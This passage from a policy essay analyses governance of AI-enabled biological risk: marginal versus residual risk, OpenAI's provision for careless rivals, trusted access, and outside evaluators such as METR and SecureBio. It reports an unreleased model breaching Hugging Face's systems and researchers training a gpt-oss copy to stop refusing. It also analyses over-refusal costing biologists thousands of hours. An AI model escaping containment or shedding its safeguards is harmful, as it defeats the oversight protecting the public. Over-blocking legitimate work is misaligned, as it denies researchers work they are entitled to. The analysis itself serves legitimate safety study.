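Counting every scenario at its full expected value avoids that problem, but it gives whoever supplies the most frightening estimate a lot of influence over the result. It also counts extinction as 8 billion deaths, although many people think the loss of all future generations would make it much worse.

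A more practical solution is to set separate limits for different levels of harm, as an F–N curve does. A government could allow a certain annual chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a far smaller one for an attack that kills a million. An argument about the worst case would then affect only the strictest limit. The government would also have to state in advance how sure it wanted to be. With Righetti's figures, a rule based on the central estimate would use 14,000 deaths, while a cautious rule based on the top of the range would use 305,000.

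### Whether to prohibit some risks outright

Some people reject the idea of an acceptable number of deaths from biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from arms control and humanitarian law, that treats certain risks as intolerable and prohibits them instead of managing them. The treaties against biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines follow this approach, so a country may not keep a biological weapon even if the chance of its use is low.

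A prohibition is simple, and nobody can get around it by producing a lower risk estimate. It also protects people who would be badly harmed by a decision that benefits others. These are strong arguments when every estimate can be disputed and the companies that produce the estimates want to release their models.

The weapons treaties, however, prohibit deliberate acts. AI developers do not intend their models to help terrorists, but no developer can eliminate the risk that they will. A ban on every risk of contributing to a biological attack would cover all capable chatbots and arguably biology textbooks.

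A workable prohibition would have to name the action it forbids. For example, a government could forbid anyone to publish a model's weights if independent tests had shown that the model could replace a scarce weapons specialist. The developer could still use the model internally or offer it to vetted scientists under controls. The ban would still depend on those tests, but it would not require an estimate of how many attacks might follow publication.

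Such a ban is compatible with numerical limits. HSE already treats risks above a certain level as almost never permissible and requires risks below it to be reduced. A government could ban the few irreversible releases whose worst outcome it could not accept, and set provisional numerical limits for the rest. It would then have to defend the boundary in public, including to companies whose next model was close to it.

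## Comparing a release with what is already available

A company that applies a risk limit to a new model must decide whether to count all the harm people might do with the model's help, or only the harm they could not have done with a rival's model. The two estimates can differ greatly, because an attacker who can't get help from one chatbot can try another.

Marginal risk is the total risk in the world with a release minus the total risk without it, with everything else, including rival models, unchanged. Total risk includes attacks in which nobody uses the new model. Residual risk here means the risk the safeguarded model would add if attackers had no other AI to use. The figures in the table are invented.

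| Situation | Expected deaths a year from biological attacks |
|---|---|
| No AI models | 100 |
| The new model with its safeguards, and no rivals | 120 |
| Rival models only | 150 |
| Rival models and the new model with its safeguards | 155 |

After the release, the total risk is 155 deaths a year. The new model's residual risk is 20, but its marginal risk is only 5, because most of the attackers it would help could get the same help from a rival. If the company had a limit of 10 deaths a year per model, it would have to withhold the model if the limit applied to residual risk, but could release it if the limit applied to marginal risk. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, which would be the stricter test on these figures.

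A model's marginal risk also depends on what competitors do. If the competitors in the example improved their safeguards until their models added only 10 deaths a year, the new model's marginal risk might rise from 5 deaths a year towards 20, even though its developer had changed nothing.

Marginal risk gives an odd result when two companies offer equally helpful models. Suppose that the models together add 50 deaths a year, and that every attacker could use either. Withdrawing both would save 50 people a year, but withdrawing only one would save nobody, so each company could correctly say that its marginal risk was zero. Marginal risk is useful for predicting what one company's decision will change, but it is a poor way to divide responsibility among several.

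### How small increases add up

The baseline for marginal risk rises with each release. If expected deaths start at 1,000 a year and each new model raises the current figure by 5%, ten releases bring it to about 1,630.

| Releases so far | Expected deaths a year | Added by the latest release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 50 | 5% |
| 5 | 1,276 | 61 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,629 | 78 | 63% |
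| 20 | 2,653 | 126 | 165% |

Every developer in the table could truthfully report an increase of only 5%, and a reviewer who assessed each release separately would have no reason to stop any of them. The calculation assumes that each model gives attackers something the earlier ones did not. If the later models only duplicated the earlier ones, the risk would rise more slowly or not at all.

Nobody could measure a 5% increase directly, because even the largest laboratory trial so far was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that reports a small marginal risk therefore usually relies on test scores and judgement.

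A regulator could limit the gradual rise in risk by measuring it from a fixed starting point. A cap of 20% above the original level would stop the fourth release in the example, which would take the rise to 22%. The fourth developer might complain that it had added no more risk than each of the other three, but the public is exposed to the total risk.

### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

A company can also use marginal risk to decide how strong its own safeguards should be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area but without comparable safeguards. The adjustment would presumably lower OpenAI's requirements, although the framework does not use the word "lower", because a rival's weak safeguards give OpenAI little reason to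 raise its own.

OpenAI attaches several conditions:

- it must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- it must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The need for confirmation could be a serious obstacle when the rival's model is a closed service, because outsiders can test its refusals but cannot see how well the company monitors users. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Confirmation is much easier for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

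The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI makes the assessment itself and a series of adjustments could together raise the risk significantly even if each one met the condition.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. OpenAI does not require a public acknowledgement for this ordinary judgement, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival, and the public might never learn why.

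OpenAI defines its High level in biology against a fixed 2021 baseline, so rivals' releases can only affect what OpenAI does after a model reaches that level. OpenAI must therefore acknowledge that its own model is dangerous before it can argue that rivals' models are also dangerous.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Anthropic's appendix on competitors also makes some of its duties depend on its rivals. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the company was rewriting the framework by August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the provision may change.

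### Does it help to withhold what others offer?

The case for the provision is that withholding a capability prevents little if people can get it elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological attack, and 95 of them would be equally happy with a rival's unguarded model. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would stop at most the other five. The safeguards would also keep turning away legitimate biologists, some of whom would move to the rival. OpenAI would lose the chance to notice suspicious behaviour among the users who left, and the rival might not be looking for it.

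This reasoning holds only if the rival's model is a real substitute. That model may be less capable, harder to run or unavailable in the attacker's country. An attacker may also not know which model has the weakest safeguards. If only 40 of the 100 would find and use the rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards could still stop up to 60 of them.

It also matters whether the rival can undo its mistake. The developer of a public service can fix its safeguards within days, or a government can order it to. If OpenAI had lowered its own safeguards in the meantime, the danger would continue after the rival's fix. Open weights are a better reason for OpenAI to adjust its safeguards because nobody can recall them.

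Critics worry most that the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. If four companies each blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth blocked 50%, OpenAI's condition would allow any of the four to fall to 51%, since it would still be more protective than the fifth. If all four did so, an attacker who picked a model at random would get a dangerous request through about half the time, up from about one time in nine.

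OpenAI says it included the condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but careful companies could still fall almost to the level of the worst. The only real protection against that is probably the requirement that OpenAI show each adjustment left the overall risk about the same.

Anterola and colleagues think that common minimum thresholds would reduce the pressure. Companies' thresholds are currently so hard to compare that one company can adopt weaker rules than its rivals while claiming to have made similar commitments. OpenAI now wants common standards too. According to InfoCom, the company believes they would let developers keep building more capable models without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. A binding minimum would make the adjustment provision largely unnecessary, since no rival could legally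 release a dangerous model without safeguards.

Until there is such a minimum, the provision is easiest to defend when the rival's model is openly available, at least as capable and impossible to withdraw. OpenAI could also prove its claim to outsiders most easily in those cases. If the rival's model is a closed service, OpenAI would do better to keep its safeguards and publicise the problem.

### The gpt-oss study

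OpenAI had to estimate marginal risk for one of its own releases in August 2025, when it published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss. Anyone can modify an open model, so testing only the published version would miss what others could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and their OpenAI colleagues (2025) therefore tried to create the worst-case version themselves.

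The researchers trained copies of the larger model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biological tasks. They had in mind an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify such a model but not build one from scratch. They did not release the modified copies.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could modify the model to reach the High level in biology or cyber security. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach that level. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

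Wallace and colleagues found that, on OpenAI's own biological tests, the modified model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, on one test and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. The clearest lead over other open models was on a set of practical laboratory problems, where both the modified and the original gpt-oss did significantly better. That is a reason for some concern, since practical problems are closer to what holds novices back than factual questions are.

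The study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the researchers did not give those models the same additional training. An attacker could have improved DeepSeek R1 too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, since they had limited training data and used fairly simple tools.

For the comparison with o3, the researchers used a version that did not refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by evading the public version's safeguards. The public could not use that version, so if o3's safeguards worked well, gpt-oss gave attackers more new help than the similar scores suggest.

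OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge by removing some hazardous material from its training data and halving the amount of certain biological data. This seemed to make little difference, because the model's biological scores were about what one would expect from its general ability. The result is discouraging, since reducing what a model learns is one of the few precautions that could still work after its weights are released.

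Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could do so little after publishing the weights. That could equally be a reason to give a release's total contribution to risk at least as much attention as its effect at the time of release, since a model that cannot be withdrawn will still be there when conditions change. The researchers partly agree, warning that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any one of them being a clear jump. They want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

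Open models have improved greatly since then. Teran reported in spring 2026 that Chinese models were increasingly competitive, though Alibaba might be moving from open to closed releases. Open biological design tools have advanced too. RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool from the University of Washington, is about ten times faster than its predecessor.

An open model would be dangerous by OpenAI's standards if it matched what the company first treated as High in July 2025, even if it fell short of today's best closed models. It is plausible that one already has or soon will, but general test scores are not enough to tell. Someone would have to repeat OpenAI's worst-case study on the newer models. If one of them did reach High, OpenAI could invoke its adjustment provision, and gpt-oss would have been one of the releases that led to that point.

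### What control survives release

The main difference between the four release conditions is what the company can still do once people are using the model.

| Release condition | What the developer can still do | How control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Monitor all use, restrict the model or shut it down | Someone steals the model, an employee misuses it, or it escapes from a test |
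| Trusted access | Check users in advance, monitor them and revoke access | An attacker passes the checks, steals an account or already works for an approved organisation |
| Public service | Refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts and withdraw the model | An attacker evades the refusals or returns under another name |
| Open weights | Publish a safer version, which nobody has to use | Users remove the safeguards and keep their copies |

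Even internal use carries some risk. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why the company should not rely only on isolated test environments. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses in which a model can operate tools.

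Anterola and colleagues adjust expected harm for the release condition with an exposure multiplier, which they set at 1 for a public service. To calculate it, they multiply the share of attackers who get access by how much of the model's ability those attackers can use, how much they can use the model, and how often the company fails to detect them. They then add an amount for leaks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novice attackers pass a trusted access check, that they can use 80% of the model's ability at half the normal volume, and that the company misses 20% of them. The product of these is 0.004. Adding 0.001 for leaks gives a multiplier of 0.005, so the exposure is half a percent of that from a public service.

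If the attackers are a skilled team and 90% of such teams pass the check, the multiplier rises to 0.073, about 15 times as high. Vetting works worst against the people who could do the most harm, because they often have real qualifications and employers. Anterola and colleagues make a similar assumption. In their figures, trusted access gives the most sophisticated attackers 90 times as much exposure as the least skilled.

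Leaks can matter more than vetting. If the allowance for leaks in the novice example rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the multiplier would be 0.104, however carefully the company checked its users. So a company that offers a powerful model only to trusted users still needs good security for the weights.

Anterola and colleagues publish assumed multipliers for cyber attacks but none for biology. They also assign open weights a multiplier of 2 for every type of attacker, which is unlikely to be right for all of them because a novice may be unable to run a large model at home, while a skilled team could modify it extensively. The formula is most useful as a list of things an auditor should measure, such as how many false applications a company approves.

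### Trusted access in practice

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind shows how much release conditions can change a model's answers. The latest version, released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. The two differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly.

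OpenAI treats both models as High in biology and says that GPT-Rosalind still refuses to help make biological weapons. To get access, an organisation must show a legitimate life sciences mission, a credible use, and adequate governance and access controls. A qualified person must review the model's output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision.

Government bodies apply separately, for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI also runs a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, which will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab access to its models. Defenders are a natural group to admit first because they can help reduce the risk the model creates by using it to develop vaccines or detect outbreaks.

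Anthropic exempts vetted users from some of its biological filters. Its most restrictive release was Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected cyber security partners in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Teran mentions reports of unauthorised access within days.

The same failure could be worse in biology. A software company that learns of a weakness can often release a fix quickly, whereas a new vaccine needs trials and factories. Defenders in biology would therefore need a longer head start before the public gets the same capability. They would also need to use that time well, and a company cannot ensure that just by giving them access to a model.

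Trusted access is less fair to small applicants. OpenAI approves organisations, and a large drug company can document its governance more easily than a small laboratory or an independent researcher. Those without access have to use the public model, which refuses more often. If companies want to claim the benefits of these programmes, they should report how many applicants they reject and from which countries.

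### Medical benefits and the cost of refusing

The benefits of a capable biology model could be large. In RAND's podcast, Guerra hopes AI will speed up the discovery of treatments for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's. OpenAI's own tests suggest rapid progress, though doing well on them is still far from curing patients. According to Infobae, GPT-Rosalind's success rate on tasks from practising scientists rose from 44.0% to 61.3% between the last two versions.

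Refusals reduce those benefits, and biologists who spoke to Teran said that safeguards often restrict harmless work. Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block many more legitimate requests than dangerous ones. If a service received a million biological questions a day and 100 were dangerous, a filter that blocked 95% of the dangerous questions and 2% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 20,000 legitimate ones. If each wrongly blocked question delayed a researcher by ten minutes, researchers would lose more than 3,300 hours a day, about the daily working time of 400 people.

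Preventing an epidemic may justify mistakenly blocking that many legitimate questions, but the blocks are still a loss. A company could reduce their number without weakening the filter for the public by exempting researchers in a trusted access programme. If those researchers asked half of the legitimate questions, the mistaken blocks would fall to about 10,000.

Companies should measure benefits against the same baseline as risks. If attackers could get a model's help elsewhere, researchers probably could too. A company that claims a small marginal risk because rivals offer the same capability cannot also take credit for every discovery its users make. For example, if its model helped save 2,000 lives a year but rivals' models would have helped save 1,900 of them, the marginal benefit of the release would be 100 lives, which is what the company should weigh against the marginal risk.

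The two baselines can differ, though. If a model is much safer than its rivals and equally useful to scientists, persuading people to switch to it would reduce the total risk. A company could also design a model that helps more with vaccines than with weapons, as far as the biology allows.

### Whether benefits to some can offset risks to others

Suppose a model would save 2,000 lives a year through better medicine but create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, so a simple sum favours the release.

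Many people would still hesitate, because the sum leaves out who gains and who loses. If the medical benefits reached everyone equally, each of the world's 8 billion people would have a 1 in 4 million chance a year of being saved and a 1 in 8 million chance of being killed. Everyone would be better off on balance, and it would be hard to say that anyone had been sacrificed for someone else.

The result changes if only a tenth of the population can afford the new medicines. The other nine-tenths would then suffer 900 of the 1,000 expected deaths and get nothing in return. Some economists would still call the release efficient if the winners could compensate the losers and remain better off, but probably nobody would pay that compensation. If a life is worth $8 million, compensating for a million deaths would cost $8 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay.

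The size of the disaster matters as well. In most decades the model would save 20,000 lives and there would be no epidemic, so the release would look like an obvious success. In about one decade in a hundred, an epidemic would kill a million people. A society might reasonably refuse that gamble even if the release saved lives on average, because an epidemic that large could also overwhelm hospitals and governments.

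Benefits can sometimes offset a catastrophic risk. People who die for lack of a treatment are also victims of a decision, although they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack. A rule that gave their deaths no weight would prohibit much ordinary biological research, which carries a small risk of a serious accident. Benefits can count in favour of a release if the people at risk have a real share in them and the company has no safer way to provide most of them.

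In practice, there is often a safer option than public release. Suppose that trusted access would save 1,700 of the 2,000 lives while causing only 50 expected deaths a year. Opening the model to the public would then save 300 more people but cause 950 more expected deaths, so the company should not do it. Public release looked worthwhile when compared with withholding the model because that comparison credited it with medical benefits that trusted access could also provide.

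The answer would change if the vetting were so slow or narrow that trusted access saved only 600 people. Opening the model to the public would then save another 1,400, more than the 950 expected deaths it would add. A company that wants to keep a dangerous capability from the public therefore has a good reason to make its trusted access programme easy for legitimate scientists to join, including those in poorer countries.

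## Who can check a company's decision, and what follows if it breaks its word

An AI company can misjudge the risk of a release, or judge it correctly and then fail to take the precautions it promised. The public is protected from either failure only if someone other than the decision-maker can discover it and act.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

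A restaurant is accountable to a food inspector in this sense, because the inspector can enter the kitchen, ask why the fridge is warm, decide that the food is unsafe and close the restaurant. Posting a hygiene policy in the window makes a restaurant more transparent, but it doesn't let diners inspect the kitchen or close the restaurant.

Responsibility is the duty to do the job properly, whether or not anyone is checking. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that outside evaluators do not reduce the company's accountability and that the safety of its models remains its responsibility. The claim about responsibility is clearly right, since Anthropic makes the decisions. Whether Anthropic is accountable in Bovens's sense depends on what anyone can do when the evaluators find a problem.

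### Whether a company can answer to itself

Bovens's definition doesn't work if the actor and the forum are the same person. Someone who promises herself to stop smoking can also excuse herself for breaking the promise, so she faces a consequence only as long as she wants to. "Self-accountability" in this strict sense is closer to self-discipline, which may work well but which nobody else can rely on.

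Some people within a company can hold others to account. A board can question the chief executive, reject their answer and dismiss them. This makes the executive accountable to the board, but it does not make the company accountable to anyone. If the board and the chief executive agree to take a risk that the public would reject, nobody inside the company has the power to stop them.

Internal bodies are therefore most useful against haste, mistakes and disobedience, and much less useful against an interest that everyone in the company shares, such as launching a profitable model before a competitor does.

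### Boards, risk officers and staff

Anthropic says that under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the rules, decides how to interpret them, approves releases under them and receives complaints that someone has broken them. One person who does all of this will know the policy very well but is also likely to defend it.

Anthropic has taken some precautions against this. Staff can send a complaint to an executive who does not report to the officer, and at least one director receives any complaint about the officer's conduct. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and it updates the board on complaints every quarter. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

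The board usually receives a Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the danger from its models, only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The directors can still replace the chief executive, the most serious consequence available inside the company. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to be able to choose a majority of the directors. This makes the board more independent than most, provided that the Trust uses its power.

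OpenAI's internal safety group only advises, but under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework the board can reverse management's decisions. That gives the board the power that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The directors meet in private, so the public can't tell how hard they question management.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a mistake that shows both the value and the limits of internal checks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months in the company's exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. The danger was probably smaller than it would have been with the public, since a company knows who its contractors are. Anthropic reported the error itself, under a policy that requires it to disclose departures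 from its stated safeguards.

But nobody outside the company had noticed the gap, and the policy sets no penalty for it. The Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, though Constantin notes that it had not done so. The same August report includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude may well spot errors, but its review can't be independent because Anthropic trains it.

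Employees can also raise their concerns outside the company. On 8 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he was resigning because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. A resignation can alert the public and embarrass the employer, but it also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

### A scorecard of the frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of how companies promise to manage their risks. They assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with their reasons, the relevant quotations and a suggested improvement.

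Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
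| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies also have the least excuse. Nobody yet knows how to measure biological risk well, but banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and it scored 75%. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

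Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Without a stated limit, a company can answer any critical reviewer by saying it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" in passages about pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can hardly break its promise. They conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their practices than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

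The percentages look more precise than they are. The researchers judged documents, so a careful company that writes little will score badly, and may score below a careless one that writes well. They acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective and that they focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was. Their standard comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the scorecard, and other experts might have weighted the criteria differently. A difference of two or three points between companies means little. The low scores on risk tolerance are more convincing, because anyone can check the frameworks for a number.

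Anthropic's score of 34% also predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The new policy would probably score higher on transparency, because it requires regular Risk Reports and sets rules for outside review, but lower on treating risks, because it dropped the general pledge to pause.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside reviewer avoids some of the conflicts of interest inside a company, but usually knows much less than insiders do. To try to solve this, Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to do so with a team from METR.

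Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access.

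| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrowly defined investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as at the second level |

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic can redact only certain narrow categories of information. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic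 on something else.

These rights had been in doubt days earlier, when Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

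### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic chooses its evaluators, but it does not pay METR. Tom's Hardware reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments, so it could probably keep operating after a dispute with Anthropic.

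The arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is more commercial. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm them. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but also that no settled system exists for funding this work. One remedy would be for all the large developers to pay into a common fund and for someone else to assign the evaluators.

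Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for financial auditors.

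Anthropic's policy has a conflict-of-interest rule for outside reviews. It excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in Anthropic, or who are related to, in a relationship with or living with one of its employees. It allows ordinary friendships, and the field is so small that a stricter rule might leave few qualified reviewers. A government could enlarge the pool over time by paying to train evaluators who have never worked in the same circles.

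Staffing may be the more immediate problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Six people with good access will find things that nobody outside could have found, but if they report nothing on a subject, they may simply not have had time to examine it.

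Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR can question and judge Anthropic, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity.

Publicity puts some pressure on companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported part of its February 2026 Risk Report. The reviewers had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Another METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR is evidently willing to criticise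 the company, but neither project was about biology.

### Who checks the biology

SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It published a pilot review of the previous report. It has the lowest level of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The specialist reviewer is therefore less free than METR to disagree publicly about the danger that Anthropic most often cites to justify its safeguards.

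The risk of helping an attacker justifies removing dangerous details, but not a veto over the whole review. Anthropic could let SecureBio say publicly, without giving details, whether it agrees with the company's conclusion, which would not help an attacker. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

The timing of reviews also matters. SecureBio is examining a report on models that Anthropic had already released. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination* for Claude Mythos 5.1, by outside critics, calls for a third party to see all the non-public evidence behind such a determination, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions for every major release. It calls this especially important because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and was less confident than before.

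Government institutes could do some of this checking. They can have information about would-be attackers that no company has, and their funding doesn't depend on an AI developer's goodwill. But the British and American institutes rely largely on voluntary cooperation, and neither can block a model's release if it disagrees with the company about the biological risk.

Outsiders can check some promises without special access. SecureBio regularly puts the same 542 biology questions, written by specialists with doctorates, to publicly available models. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that system cards show how well safeguards worked at launch but not what happens later. SecureBio followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most changed little, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless questions to about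 57%.

That change was probably an improvement for scientists, and detecting it did not require Anthropic's permission. The same method could also show whether a company had quietly weakened its refusals of dangerous questions, but not how a model behaves inside the company or whether the company bans people who keep asking such questions.

### Five suspected cases of biological misuse

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, including the five biological cases. It is a good test of voluntary disclosure, because no customer, regulator or court forced the company to publish it.

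ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes one of the cases. Someone asked Claude to help write a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better, and Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company accepted that such research could lead to better vaccines but said it could also make the virus more dangerous.

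Besides listing suspicious users, Anthropic said in the report that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, had been well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Their safeguards were meant mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic could no longer give the same assurance about its current models, so it had restricted a much wider range of biological research. This was unusually frank for a company about to sell shares to the public.

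Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic did not name the people involved, so they could not give their side, and only the company has the conversations. Even METR could not check the cases under its later agreement, because customer data are off limits. Privacy is a good reason for that rule, but the rule prevents the outsiders with the best access from examining evidence of attempted misuse. Anthropic could give a reviewer anonymised transcripts, or a government agency could obtain the originals through legal process.

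Without verification, readers had to choose between competing descriptions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* quotes the company's cautious statement that the scientists used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says researchers used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic had not claimed. The grant application could have come from an ordinary virologist.

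The number of cases is also hard to interpret. The five cases could be every serious attempt on Anthropic's systems or only a tenth of them. They are weak evidence about the newest safeguards, since the biological cases did not involve the company's most powerful models. To judge how well the filters work, a reviewer would need to plant test requests and count how many got through.

The report is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest. It warned governments and competitors about a real problem, and it also helped Anthropic explain to frustrated biologists why its filters are so strict. A company that had found five similar cases and thought they would hurt its share price could have kept quiet. California requires developers to report some incidents, but those involving biological weapons must be reported only if they cause actual harm, so a developer would not have to report a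 request it had blocked.

### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one.

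The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only the kinds of incident listed in the law count, including those in which a model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

This definition is much broader than the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where "catastrophic risk" means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under Californian law but probably not under the policy.

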